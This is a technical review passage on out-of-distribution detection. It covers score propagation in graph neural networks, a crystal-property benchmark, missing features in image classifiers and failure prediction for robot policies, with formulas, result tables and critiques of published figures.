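A graph consists of nodes (the items) and edges (the links between them). In node classification, a model learns from nodes with known labels and predicts the labels of the rest. Cora, a standard test set, has 2,708 papers and 5,429 citation links, and the model must sort the papers into seven topics.

Graph neural networks (GNNs) do this by message passing. In each layer, every node collects its neighbours' vectors, combines them with its own and passes the result through a trained transformation. One widely used type, the graph convolutional network, gives node $i$ the new vector

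$$h_i' = \sigma\Bigl(W \sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} \frac{h_j}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\Bigr).$$

Here $h_j$ is the current vector of node $j$, $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of node $i$, and $d_i$ is the number of those neighbours plus one, because each node also counts as its own neighbour. $W$ contains the trained weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. After two layers, a node's logits depend on its neighbours and their neighbours. Even a plain energy score therefore uses some structure if its logits come from a GNN, and the dispute is about whether the score should use the links again.

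Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks* that a node's score should follow the graph's structure. A node's neighbours influence how it is generated, so linked nodes tend to come from similar distributions even when their labels differ. Labels are also scarce in most graphs, which makes any single node's score unreliable. The neighbours' scores provide extra measurements of nearly the same quantity.

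Detecting an odd node in a graph differs from detecting an odd graph, as *A Survey of Graph Neural Networks in Real world* (2024) explains. In graph-level detection, each input is a complete graph, such as a molecule or a crystal, and the inputs are independent of each other, as photographs are. The structure lies inside the input. *GOOD-D* (2022), which needs no class labels, measures how badly a new graph fits the regularities of the training graphs at three levels: single nodes, the whole graph, and groups of similar graphs. It puts the three errors on a common scale, using their means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ on the training graphs, and adds them:

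$$s_G = \sum_{\ell \,\in\, \{\text{node},\, \text{graph},\, \text{group}\}} \frac{s_G^{(\ell)} - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}.$$

In node-level detection the inputs themselves depend on each other, and most of the argument about structure concerns this case.

### GNNSafe: averaging scores over links

Wu and colleagues' method, GNNSafe, starts from an ordinary GNN classifier and computes the energy score of each node from its logits, with the same formula as for images. It then replaces each node's score with a mixture of that score and its neighbours' average, and repeats this for a few rounds:

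$$s_i^{\text{new}} = \alpha\, s_i + \frac{1-\alpha}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} s_j.$$

Here $s_i$ is the current score of node $i$, $\alpha$ is the weight given to that score, and $|N(i)|$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$. By default, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the update is applied twice. This step, called score propagation, has no parameters to train, so the method remains post-hoc.

Suppose a node scores 2 and its two neighbours score 8 and 9, where a higher score means the node is more likely to be OOD. (Energies are often negative, but adding a constant to all of them doesn't affect the example.) The neighbours' average is 8.5, so one round moves the node's score to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8.5 = 5.25. This corrects an error if the node and its neighbours are all OOD, but creates one if the node is ordinary and happens to have two OOD neighbours.

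The table gives AUROCs from Wu and colleagues. All columns except the third use the same kind of graph convolutional network. Graph posterior networks, an earlier design, estimate how densely the training data covers each node's surroundings in embedding space, then spread this evidence along the links.

| OOD nodes | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | Graph posterior network | GNNSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
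| Cora, randomly generated graph | 0.709 | 0.717 | 0.775 | 0.875 |
| Cora, blended node features | 0.854 | 0.862 | 0.859 | 0.934 |
| Cora, held-out topics | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.903 | 0.928 |
| Amazon photo products, held-out categories | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.927 | 0.974 |
| Computer science co-authors, held-out fields | 0.949 | 0.959 | 0.837 | 0.972 |
| Twitch users, other regions | 0.336 | 0.512 | 0.517 | 0.668 |
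| arXiv papers, later years | 0.639 | 0.642 | out of memory | 0.711 |

Propagation improved the energy score in every row. The Mahalanobis distance, which was effective at detecting text from other sources, did poorly here, with AUROCs between 0.467 and 0.676 on Cora. Graph posterior networks also use the links but often did worse than the energy score without propagation, so using the graph's structure does not guarantee better detection.

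GNNSafe's results on Twitch varied widely by region. The ID nodes were German users, and the OOD nodes came from the Spanish, French and Russian networks. GNNSafe reached 0.879 on the Russian network but 0.491 on the Spanish one. ODIN, an image method that rescales the logits and slightly alters the input, reached 0.838 on the Spanish network. ODIN's three regional results average 0.674, just above GNNSafe's 0.668, although the summary table in the same paper lists 0.582 for ODIN.

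### When averaging helps

A small calculation shows what the averaging can and cannot do. Suppose a share $p$ of every node's neighbours have the same status as the node itself, ID or OOD, and let $g$ be the gap between the mean OOD score and the mean ID score. After one round, the gap is

$$g' = g\,\bigl[\alpha + (1-\alpha)(2p-1)\bigr].$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, this becomes $g' = pg$, so averaging never widens the gap. It helps by reducing noise. If each node has four neighbours and their errors are independent, one round cuts the standard deviation of the noise to 56% of its original value. Averaging then helps when $p$ is above roughly 0.56, and helps most when $p$ is close to 1. In practice the threshold is higher, because message passing has already mixed the neighbours' errors and because some nodes have more neighbours of the wrong kind than others. If a method ignores the node's own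 score ($\alpha = 0$), the gap changes sign when $p$ falls below one half, and the ranking reverses.

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Score Propagation in Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection*, modelled this condition formally. Two nodes are linked with probability $\eta_{\text{intra}}$ if they have the same status and $\eta_{\text{inter}}$ if they don't. Propagation is likely to help when $\eta_{\text{intra}}$ is much larger than $\eta_{\text{inter}}$, and to be useless or harmful when it is similar or smaller. In their toy example, six nodes start with perfect scores of 0 and 1, but most links join nodes of different status, and one round of averaging raises the error rate from 0 to 100%. Their theorem concerns sums of neighbours' scores, though, and a wider gap between sums doesn't by itself mean a better ranking, because summing also increases the noise.

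Many real graphs violate the condition. Graphs in which linked nodes usually share a class are called homophilic, and those in which they usually don't are heterophilic. When whole classes serve as OOD data, heterophily means many links between ID and OOD nodes. Ma and colleagues tested two heterophilic networks of Wikipedia pages, Chameleon and Squirrel, alongside three homophilic graphs. They also proposed a repair called GRASP, which adds links before averaging:

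1. Take the 5% of unlabelled nodes with the highest maximum softmax probability as probably ID, and the 5% with the lowest as probably OOD.
2. For each training node, which is certainly ID, compare its number of links to the first group with its number of links to the second.
3. Join the half of the training nodes with the best ratios to each other, and average the scores over the enlarged graph for eight rounds.

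The added links increase the influence of known ID nodes that connect mainly to other ID nodes. The table shows AUROCs for two plain scores, each used alone, with simple averaging, and with GRASP.

| Graph | Max. probability | with averaging | with GRASP | Nearest neighbour | with averaging | with GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.846 | 0.880 | 0.935 | 0.709 | 0.737 | 0.915 |
| Amazon photo products | 0.893 | 0.953 | 0.967 | 0.847 | 0.924 | 0.974 |
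| Co-authors | 0.943 | 0.972 | 0.978 | 0.901 | 0.955 | 0.965 |
| Chameleon | 0.580 | 0.504 | 0.769 | 0.579 | 0.498 | 0.763 |
| Squirrel | 0.485 | 0.362 | 0.611 | 0.547 | 0.540 | 0.602 |

Simple averaging helped on all three homophilic graphs and hurt on both heterophilic ones. GNNSafe's mean over the five graphs was 0.732, compared with 0.751 for plain energy. On Squirrel, the plain probability score was slightly worse than chance before averaging, so averaging reinforced a misleading signal.

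The nearest-neighbour results bear on the view that a good embedding is enough. The nearest-neighbour score came first in every row of the text benchmark by Baran and colleagues. On Cora, it did clearly worse than the maximum probability until GRASP added the graph's links, which improved its result by 21 points.

Homophily alone does not determine whether averaging scores over neighbors helps. On a large homophilic graph of Reddit posts, GNNSafe reached 0.320, compared with 0.441 for plain energy and 0.985 for GRASP. On a large heterophilic graph of Wikipedia pages, averaging helped, and GNNSafe reached 0.603 compared with 0.290 for energy. The quality of the initial score matters as well as the links, and neither is known before the OOD nodes appear.

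### Extreme scores and synthetic outliers

Averaging also spreads mistakes. If an OOD node scores 8 and its three OOD neighbours score 8, 9 and −20, the last because the classifier labels it with great confidence, the neighbours' average is −1. Averaging that with the node's own score lowers it to 3.5, although all four nodes are OOD. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*, trace such extreme scores to the training loss, which does not fix the overall level of the logits, a weakness of the energy score already seen with images.

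Their method, NodeSafe, adds two terms to the training loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{bound}} = \frac{1}{\bar r}\,\mathbb E\bigl[(\lVert z\rVert_2 - \bar r)^2\bigr], \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{1}{\bar s}\,\mathbb E\Bigl[\bigl(\textstyle\sum_c z_c - \bar s\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average length of the logit vectors and $\bar s$ the average sum of their entries. The first term pushes all logit vectors towards the same length, which limits the energy. The second discourages shifting all logits together, because that changes their sum. Yang and colleagues derive an upper limit of $\log C + \bar r/\sqrt C$ on the negative energy for $C$ classes, but this limit is wrong for confident predictions. With seven classes and logits (10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), the negative energy is 10.0, while the formula gives 5.7. A looser limit of $\log C + \bar r$ holds, so limiting the length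 of the logit vectors still limits the energy.

NodeSafe cut FPR95 on Cora from 73.2% to 25.6% for the randomly generated graph, but only from 30.8% to 29.4% for held-out topics. It requires retraining, so it lacks the main convenience of a post-hoc detector.

Training can also include examples of OOD nodes. Training a version of GNNSafe with another Twitch network as OOD data raised the Twitch AUROC from 0.668 to 0.954. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models*, point out that such methods generally assume access to real OOD nodes. Developers rarely have such nodes, and any they do have may differ from those that appear later.

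*GOLD* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) therefore generates artificial outliers from the ID data alone. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, a generator learns to imitate the GNN's embeddings of ID nodes. In the second, the GNN and a small detector network learn to give real embeddings low energy and generated ones high energy, while still classifying the real nodes correctly. This changes the GNN's embeddings, moving them away from the imitations, and the generator must then learn to imitate the new ones. The alternation keeps the artificial outliers close to the ID data, where they are most useful.

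The table compares FPR95 in Wang and colleagues' results, with the three Cora tests averaged.

| OOD nodes | Energy | GNNSafe | NodeSafe | GOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch users, other regions | 91.6% | 76.2% | 47.0% | 1.8% |
| Cora | 65.2% | 47.4% | 26.0% | 17.8% |
| arXiv papers, later years | 90.8% | 87.0% | 84.3% | 80.6% |

Removing the alternation, so that the generator produced its outliers only once, lowered the AUROC from 0.995 to 0.846 on Twitch and to below that of GNNSafe on Cora. *Harnessing Feature Resonance under Arbitrary Target Alignment for Out-of-Distribution Node Detection* (2025) also trains on synthetic OOD nodes, along with real nodes that it first identifies as likely OOD, and reports an average FPR95 reduction of 18.5% compared with earlier methods.

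No method did well on the arXiv papers, where OOD means published after 2017. A later paper can easily belong to a known subject, so much of the shift is in the background. The classifier labels only about half of the ID papers correctly, and Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness of their artificial outliers to this low accuracy. When they replaced the artificial outliers with real papers from the intervening years, the AUROC rose from 0.739 to 0.789.

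### Where test sets put the OOD nodes

The largest gains from propagation come from tests that group the OOD nodes together. For the first row of the GNNSafe table, Wu and colleagues generated a new graph with random links and counted all its nodes as OOD. Every neighbour of an OOD node is then also OOD, so $p = 1$. The same is true of Twitch, where the OOD users belong to separate networks. Repeated averaging within a separate, connected graph drives all its scores towards one value, so the task becomes detecting an OOD graph, which is easier than detecting individual OOD nodes.

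Held-out topics are a harder test because ID and OOD papers cite each other. On Cora, propagation added 15.8 points of AUROC to the energy score for the generated graph and 1.4 points for held-out topics. Part of the difference is that energy already did well on held-out topics and had less room to improve. In the figures that Yang and colleagues list, propagation still reduced FPR95 on held-out topics from 41.1% to 30.8%. Even held-out topics favour averaging in a homophilic graph, since papers on an unknown topic mostly cite others on the same topic.

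Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Spreading Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, object that OOD nodes in these tests never interact with their surroundings. They propose an alternative based on a model of epidemics. A few random nodes start as OOD, and at each step every OOD node converts each of its normal neighbours with a fixed probability, replacing the neighbour's features with OOD ones. The detector has to work at every stage of the spread. The classifier learns without the graph, so its scores contain no information from neighbours until propagation adds it.

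When converted nodes could not recover, plain energy outperformed GNNSafe on two of the three graphs, even though spreading produces clusters of converted nodes, which might be expected to favour propagation. Plain energy had an average AUROC of 0.964 on Cora, compared with 0.935 for GNNSafe, and 0.936 on a social network of LastFM users, compared with 0.837. On a simulated outbreak of COVID-19 that began with a single case, the two were nearly equal, at 0.805 and 0.807.

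The earlier calculation suggests why. Early in an outbreak, the few OOD nodes have mostly normal neighbours, and later many nodes lie on the border between the two groups. In both situations, $p$ is low for these nodes. Plain energy was also already accurate without averaging, so there was little noise to remove.

Um and colleagues' own detector, EDBD, gives more weight to neighbours with similar energy and averages less where the energies around a node differ. It scored 0.975 on Cora and 0.941 on LastFM, a small improvement on plain energy, and it also slightly outperformed GNNSafe on held-out classes. But both adjustments depend on the initial scores, so EDBD cannot distinguish an OOD node with a score of 2 between neighbours scoring 8 and 9 from a normal node on the border. It therefore corrects fewer of the mistakes that propagation was meant to fix.

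*Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection Goes Neighborhood Shaping* scores each node by the amount of disagreement in its neighborhood. It also proposes test sets that separate ID from OOD nodes by their link patterns.

### Networks whose nodes carry text

In many networks each node has a text, such as a paper's abstract, a product description or a user's profile. The group behind GOLD built a set of tests for such networks. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Meets Topology*, cover 11 datasets and create OOD nodes in four ways:

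- Changes to the text or its embedding. The tests replace words with synonyms or antonyms and add typing errors, or blend a node's embedding with those of other nodes.
- Changes to the links. One test rewires the network at random, and another links nodes according to how similar their texts are. A third leaves the links alone and swaps texts between nodes.
- Held-out classes. A language model picks classes that are either close to the known ones, such as machine learning and theory, or far from them, such as machine learning and music.
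- Natural divisions of the data, such as the year of publication.

The swapped texts make the best case for using structure. They imitate a hijacked account that starts posting out of character. Every text and every link in the network is ordinary, and only their combination is odd, so a detector that looks only at texts or only at links cannot detect the swap. Score averaging works poorly here, because a single hijacked account has normal neighbours, whose scores would pull its own back towards normal. An attacker who can add links could exploit the same effect.

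Wang and colleagues' detector, TNT-OOD, instead learns how texts and links fit together in ID data. It computes one embedding of each node from its text and another from its surroundings, and trains the two to match. They report consistent improvements over earlier detectors across the four kinds of test. Some of the tests are questionable measures of novelty, though. A product description with a few synonyms and typing errors still describes the same product, and swapping a text with another from the same class leaves the correct label unchanged. Flagging such nodes may therefore reject correct predictions, as with the Yelp reviews.

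## The view that training discards what detection needs: crystals and image classifiers

Averaging scores over links can strengthen a weak signal, but it cannot restore information the network has lost. The third view is that ordinary training causes this loss. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue this for image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. *MOOD*, a 2026 benchmark by Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, tests a related claim on graph neural networks that predict the properties of crystals.

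### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Training rewards a classifier only for telling its own classes apart. A dog looks nothing like a car or a truck, but a network trained only on cars and trucks need not learn features that capture the difference. Li and colleagues conclude that detectors built on such a network measure the wrong thing. Distance scores measure whether an embedding is unusual, and confidence scores measure whether the network is uncertain between known labels. An input from another distribution may have an ordinary embedding and receive a confident label.

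The algebra of the final layer shows how little training demands. Each logit is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries plus a constant, $z_k = w_k^\top h + b_k$, and the class probabilities depend only on differences between logits:

$$z_i - z_j = (w_i - w_j)^\top h + (b_i - b_j).$$

With $K$ classes, these differences depend on at most $K-1$ independent directions in the embedding. A three-class network with 512 activations uses at most two directions, and changes in the other 510 have no effect on its predictions. The training loss neither requires nor prevents useful information in those other directions, so some may survive by chance or from pretraining, as it did in RoBERTa before fine-tuning. A trained classifier may therefore lack information useful for detection, and only experiments can show how often it does.

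Li and colleagues constructed a case in which the features needed for detection are missing. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test pictures correctly. Its embeddings of dog pictures overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 0.537. Telling cats from vehicles doesn't require any feature that tells cats from dogs. In a second test, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with nearly the same confidence as it had for real trucks.

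Confidence scores have a further problem because some ID inputs fit several labels. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one class, so classifiers are rightly unsure about them. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as ID data, confidence scores separated them from pictures of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

### Missing features and buried features

A network with three classes can easily be made to fail in this way. A network trained on ImageNet must learn much finer features, because it has to separate more than a hundred breeds of dog. To find out how much such a network still misses, Li and colleagues trained what they call an oracle for each of four ImageNet classifiers and each OOD dataset. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on examples of both ID and OOD embeddings, then tested on held-out images. How well it separates them indicates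 how much of the difference the embedding contains. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet's thousand, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly.

Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible, which is too strong. A linear classifier divides the embedding space with a single flat boundary. If OOD embeddings fall into gaps between ID clusters, as OOD texts did in a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a nearest-neighbour score could detect inputs that the oracle misses.

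A distance score can also fail when the embedding does contain the difference between ID and OOD inputs, because the distance adds up many features that don't separate them. Suppose an embedding has 256 independent features, each with variance 1, and OOD inputs differ from ID inputs only by a shift of three standard deviations in one feature. The squared Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.97 when computed from that feature alone. When it is computed from all 256, the shift raises its mean from 256 to 265, but its standard deviation on ID inputs is about 23, so the AUROC falls to about 0.61.

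Li and colleagues measured this effect by using OOD data to choose the features for the Mahalanobis score. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the ID and OOD embeddings together, and kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best result. This raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed almost the whole gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle. But the directions that helped with one OOD dataset made others harder to detect, so a developer can't choose them without knowing what OOD inputs will arrive.

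Some improvement is possible without OOD data. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's embeddings with the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into the Euclidean distance. The AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily, even though the new matrix described the ID data less well. This fits the results of Bolluyt and Comaniciu on low-variance directions. On vision transformers, however, two scores designed to discount irrelevant directions using only ID data, ViM and a modified Mahalanobis distance, were little better than the plain Mahalanobis distance and sometimes worse.

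Larger encoders reduce both problems, but slowly. The largest that Li and colleagues tested was a version of DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on 142 million images. On ImageNet-OOD, its maximum softmax probability had an FPR95 of 56.2%, compared with 83.2% for a ResNet-18. Its oracle still had an error of more than 5%, and the best of six ordinary scores did much worse than the oracle. This partly supports the view that a good embedding is enough, since the embedding contains most of the signal. For such encoders, failure to extract the signal seems to be at least as large a problem as missing signal.

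Adding a class for unfamiliar inputs helps only if developers can guess what those inputs will look like. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The extra class worked for bottles and cans but not for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

### Training to predict a single number

The models in *MOOD* perform regression, predicting a number instead of a class. Each input is a crystal, represented as a graph with atoms as nodes. The network combines the atoms' vectors into one embedding $h$, and its final layer computes the prediction $\hat y = w^\top h + b$. The prediction depends on only one direction in the embedding, so by the same reasoning as before, training requires even less of the embedding than it does for a three-class classifier.

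Without classes, the maximum softmax probability and the energy are unavailable, and other scores need changes. For the Mahalanobis score, Yu and colleagues replaced the classes with clusters of training embeddings. They could keep only the part of ViM that measures how far an embedding lies outside the main directions of variation. ASH barely helped, and they suggest that it relies on a pattern of sparse activations that softmax training produces. Embedding length did no better than guessing, perhaps because it reflects the size of the predicted property rather than how familiar the crystal is.

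The benchmark covers five properties and four network designs. Yu and colleagues divided each dataset into two groups in 15 ways, six by composition (for example, whether a crystal contains oxygen) and nine by structure (for example, whether its lattice is cubic). They used the larger group as ID data and the smaller as OOD data. For each division, they trained new networks on 90% of the ID group, with three random seeds, and computed 15 detection scores from the frozen embeddings. After they dropped OOD groups of fewer than 50 crystals, 264 combinations of property, network and division remained.

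The best score was the cosine similarity to the closest training embedding, which depends only on the directions of the two vectors. Its AUROC averaged 0.531 and exceeded 0.55 in only 13.5% of the settings. The other 14 scores had average AUROCs between 0.496 and 0.526. FPR95 averaged between 93% and 95%, and guessing would give 95%.

### Telling a failing detector from an empty embedding

Such results could mean that the detectors miss a difference between ID and OOD crystals that the embeddings contain, or that the embeddings don't contain one. To find out which, Yu and colleagues trained two probes, a linear classifier and a small neural network, on embeddings labelled ID or OOD and tested them on held-out crystals. The probes work like the oracle of Li and colleagues. A better detector might help if a probe succeeds where the detectors fail, but if the probes fail too, the remedy has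 to be a different encoder.

The table shows average AUROCs by property. The last column counts the settings in which the linear probe clearly outperformed probes trained on randomly shuffled labels.

| Predicted property | Crystals | Linear probe | Average of 15 detectors | Cosine score | Probe above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 4,764 | 0.599 | 0.522 | 0.569 | 16 of 56 |
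| Shear modulus | 10,987 | 0.600 | 0.524 | 0.560 | 16 of 60 |
| Bulk modulus | 10,987 | 0.494 | 0.504 | 0.505 | 0 of 60 |
| Formation energy of perovskites | 18,928 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0 of 36 |
| Highest vibration frequency | 1,265 | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.506 | at most 1 of 52 |

The averages of 0.60 combine a minority of settings where the probe did very well with a majority where it was close to chance. Seven of the eight settings with a probe AUROC above 0.97 were divisions by oxygen or halogen content. On the last three properties, even the neural probe never exceeded 0.629. Its scores were close to the linear probe's throughout, so the flat boundary that limits the oracle of Li and colleagues does not explain the failures here.

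Yu and colleagues call the first two tasks "method bottlenecks" and the other three "encoder bottlenecks". A method bottleneck requires the linear probe to average at least 0.55 and to beat the average detector by at least 0.05. This comparison overstates the probe's advantage, since nobody would deploy the average of 15 detectors. The probe beats the cosine score alone by only 0.031 for refractive index and 0.040 for shear modulus, which moves both tasks into a third category, "mixed". The cosine score already achieves 60% to 70% of the probe's advantage over guessing, so a better detector could improve results less than the original labels suggest.

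### The same crystals on both sides of the division

The shear modulus measures how strongly a material resists a change of shape, and the bulk modulus measures how strongly it resists compression. The probe found a signal for only one of them, although both datasets describe the same crystals. *PINK* (2025), a study of heat conduction in crystals, reports that the two datasets contain the same 10,987 entries. The documentation of kgcnn, a software library for graph networks, lists the same selection rules and retrieval date for both.

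Yu and colleagues attribute the contrast to physics. Resistance to shear depends on the directions of the bonds, so a network has to represent details of the crystal's structure to predict it. Resistance to compression depends mostly on density and average bond stiffness, so a network can predict it well while discarding other details. If they are right, this is unusually clean evidence for the third view, because networks with the same designs and inputs lose different information depending on the property they learn to predict.

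Some of the published errors are hard to reconcile with that explanation. The table gives the average errors of ALIGNN, one of the four networks, in units of the base-10 logarithm of the modulus.

| Division | Shear, ID | Shear, OOD | Bulk, ID | Bulk, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a halogen | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.060 | 0.059 |
| Contains oxygen | 0.071 | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.063 |
| Cubic lattice | 0.068 | 0.119 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
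| High symmetry | 0.083 | 0.081 | 0.063 | 0.064 |

Leaving out the halides, the crystals that contain a halogen, nearly quadrupled the error for shear modulus but did not affect the error for bulk modulus. That difference might have a physical explanation, but the last two rows cannot. "Cubic" and "high symmetry" are two names for the same rule in the benchmark, so they should produce the same groups. For bulk modulus the errors are identical, but for shear modulus the error rises under only one of the names. The test groups also average 691 crystals for shear and 712 for bulk, although the same rules applied to the same crystals should give equal numbers. On the perovskite task, two of the networks had the same errors to four decimal places whether the crystals were divided by nitrogen or by oxygen.

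The duplicated rule produced clearly different errors on both tasks where the probe succeeded. On the three tasks where the probe failed, ALIGNN and a second network had identical or nearly identical errors under the two names. The contrast between the two kinds of task may therefore come partly from how the benchmark's groups were constructed.

There is also a logical difficulty, because a linear probe can always reuse the network's own prediction, which is a weighted sum of the same embedding. Halides tend to be easy to compress, which means they have a low bulk modulus. Table salt's is only about a sixth of magnesium oxide's. A network that predicts bulk modulus accurately should therefore let a probe recognise halides to some extent, even if it has discarded everything else about them.

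However, Yu and colleagues directly compared the chemical compositions of the ID and OOD groups and found substantial differences on the three failing tasks, which would be unlikely if the groups were close to random samples. The public *MOOD* data list the crystals in each group, so other researchers can check this. Until someone does, the bulk-modulus result is weak evidence that training erased the signal. The detectors' poor performance on refractive index and shear modulus does not depend on this question.

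### Methods and models outside the benchmark

*MOOD* covers only embeddings from the last layer before the output, and only networks trained for regression. Yu and colleagues did not train classifiers on the same crystals, so their results cannot show that regression makes detection hard. They also left out newer designs such as MACE, whose internal vectors rotate with the crystal and may preserve more of its structure.

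Earlier layers may contain more of the signal, because the network has had fewer steps in which to discard information about which elements are present. Lee and colleagues combined scores from several layers of an image classifier with good results. An unrelated image method, also called *MOOD*, detects easy OOD inputs at early layers without running the rest of the network. A detector could also compare chemical compositions directly, without using the network, which Yu and colleagues name as a natural next step.

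The benchmark also omits ensembles, which are sets of separately trained networks whose disagreement serves as a warning. Li and colleagues expect little from them because disagreement reflects uncertainty about the right parameters, which shrinks as the ID data grow, while OOD inputs remain just as different from the training data. In their experiment with a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training set grew. But they modelled uncertainty only in the final layer, on top of fixed features. Separately trained networks can learn different features, so the experiment is weak evidence about full ensembles.

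### What a detector should have flagged

In 111 of the 264 settings, the average error on the OOD crystals was no higher than on the ID crystals. A detector that flagged none of the OOD crystals in those settings would have scored badly on the benchmark, even though the predictions for them were no worse on average.

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, found that such harmless novelty is common. They ran more than 700 tests, each leaving one group of materials out of the training data. Their main measure was $R^2$, the share of the variation in a property that the predictions explain, where 1 is perfect. When they left out every material containing a given element, ALIGNN still predicted formation energy with an $R^2$ above 0.95 for 85% of the elements. When they left out a symmetry group, $R^2$ exceeded 0.95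 every time. A slight distortion turns a cubic crystal into another type, so removing all cubic crystals still leaves very similar crystals in the training data. Most of the left-out groups lay in regions that the training data covered well. The main exceptions were compounds containing hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen, which the models predicted badly.

The same distinction appears in *MOOD*. The cosine score averaged 0.556 on divisions by composition and 0.515 on divisions by structure. In several settings, the high-symmetry crystals used as OOD data were closer in composition to the ID average than a random sample of ID crystals was, so a score near chance is reasonable for them.

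Error did rise in the other 153 settings, and there detection improved with the size of the rise. Yu and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results of the cosine score:

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \alpha + 0.598 \, \log_{10} \frac{\text{OOD error}}{\text{ID error}}.$$

On this line, a setting in which the error doubles has an AUROC about 0.18 higher than one in which it stays the same. The relation explains 45% of the variation between settings for the cosine score, 21% for the Mahalanobis score and 15% for ViM. Even so, the cosine score's average AUROC over these settings was only 0.549. Computing the ratio requires the true properties of the OOD crystals, so a developer cannot use it to predict whether a detector will work.

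In a further test, Yu and colleagues held out crystals with rare values of the refractive index. The average error rose from 0.463 to 0.685, but the detection scores were barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.502 for the Mahalanobis score and 0.509 for the nearest-neighbour score.

Yu and colleagues also tested eight of the detectors without reference to the ID and OOD groups. They withheld predictions for the most anomalous crystals first and measured how much the remaining error fell, on a scale where 0 matches withholding at random and 1 matches withholding the worst predictions first. The detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37, so scores that could barely distinguish ID from OOD crystals were still somewhat useful for finding bad predictions.

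## The view that failure is the thing to detect: robot policies and planners

In the crystal benchmark, models often predicted unfamiliar crystals as well as familiar ones. Robots can also succeed in unfamiliar settings. An operator has to decide whether to stop the arm, and an alarm about an unfamiliar tablecloth doesn't help if the robot lays the table correctly. On the fourth view, a detector should predict failure and treat unfamiliarity as at most a clue.

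A robot can succeed in unfamiliar conditions and fail in familiar ones. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes both cases. A two-armed robot trained to clean up spills with white and grey towels usually failed when given a green one, but sometimes succeeded. A simulated arm whose task was to put a square on a peg also failed in familiar scenes, where it let the square slip, left it tilted on the peg or never picked it up.

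Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tested the distinction on five tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. They changed the objects or starting positions in some runs, then compared successes under changed conditions with failures under familiar ones. A failure detector should give the failures higher scores. Their detector, FIPER, measures how unfamiliar the embedding of the current observation is. It also samples many possible motions and measures how widely they scatter. Both measures were higher on average for the failures.

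The two scores worked much better together. When FIPER raised an alarm only if both were high, it caught 92% of failures and wrongly flagged 35% of successes. When one high score was enough to trigger an alarm, it caught every failure but flagged 95% of successes. A simpler novelty detector, which measures the distance from an observation to the nearest cluster of familiar ones, flagged 76% of successes.

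### How a robot policy acts

A policy is the learned rule a robot uses to choose its actions. Most of the policies in these experiments learned by imitating human demonstrations. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large policies built from a model pretrained on images and text, so one VLA can attempt many tasks. It receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "pick up the lid and place it on the pot". From these it predicts a short sequence of motions, often by refining random noise in several steps. The robot carries out the first few motions, takes new pictures and plans again.

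According to *SAFE* (2025), VLAs succeed in 80% to 90% of attempts at tasks from their training but in only 30% to 60% of attempts at new ones. A detector that treated every new task as a failure would be wrong about the 30% to 60% of attempts that succeed, and would defeat the purpose of a general robot.

### FAIL-Detect: learning what success looks like

FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues' method, still treats failure as a form of novelty, but measures novelty relative to successful runs. Since demonstrations are normally successful, a failing run should eventually produce observations unlike any in the demonstrations.

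Xu and colleagues compared nine scores. The most consistent, logpZO, comes from a network that learns to turn the embeddings of successful observations into random noise with a Gaussian distribution. If $Z$ is the noise vector that the network computes for a new observation, its probability density is

$$p(Z) = C \exp\bigl(-\tfrac12 \lVert Z \rVert_2^2\bigr),$$

where $C$ is a constant. The score is $\lVert Z \rVert_2^2$, so an observation that the network maps far from the origin counts as a likely failure.

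The tests covered four simulated tasks, in which the researchers raised the camera by 10 cm partway through some runs, and two tasks on a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 50%. With the best detection score in each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These figures are optimistic, because nobody knows in advance which score will be best. logpZO was among the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons.

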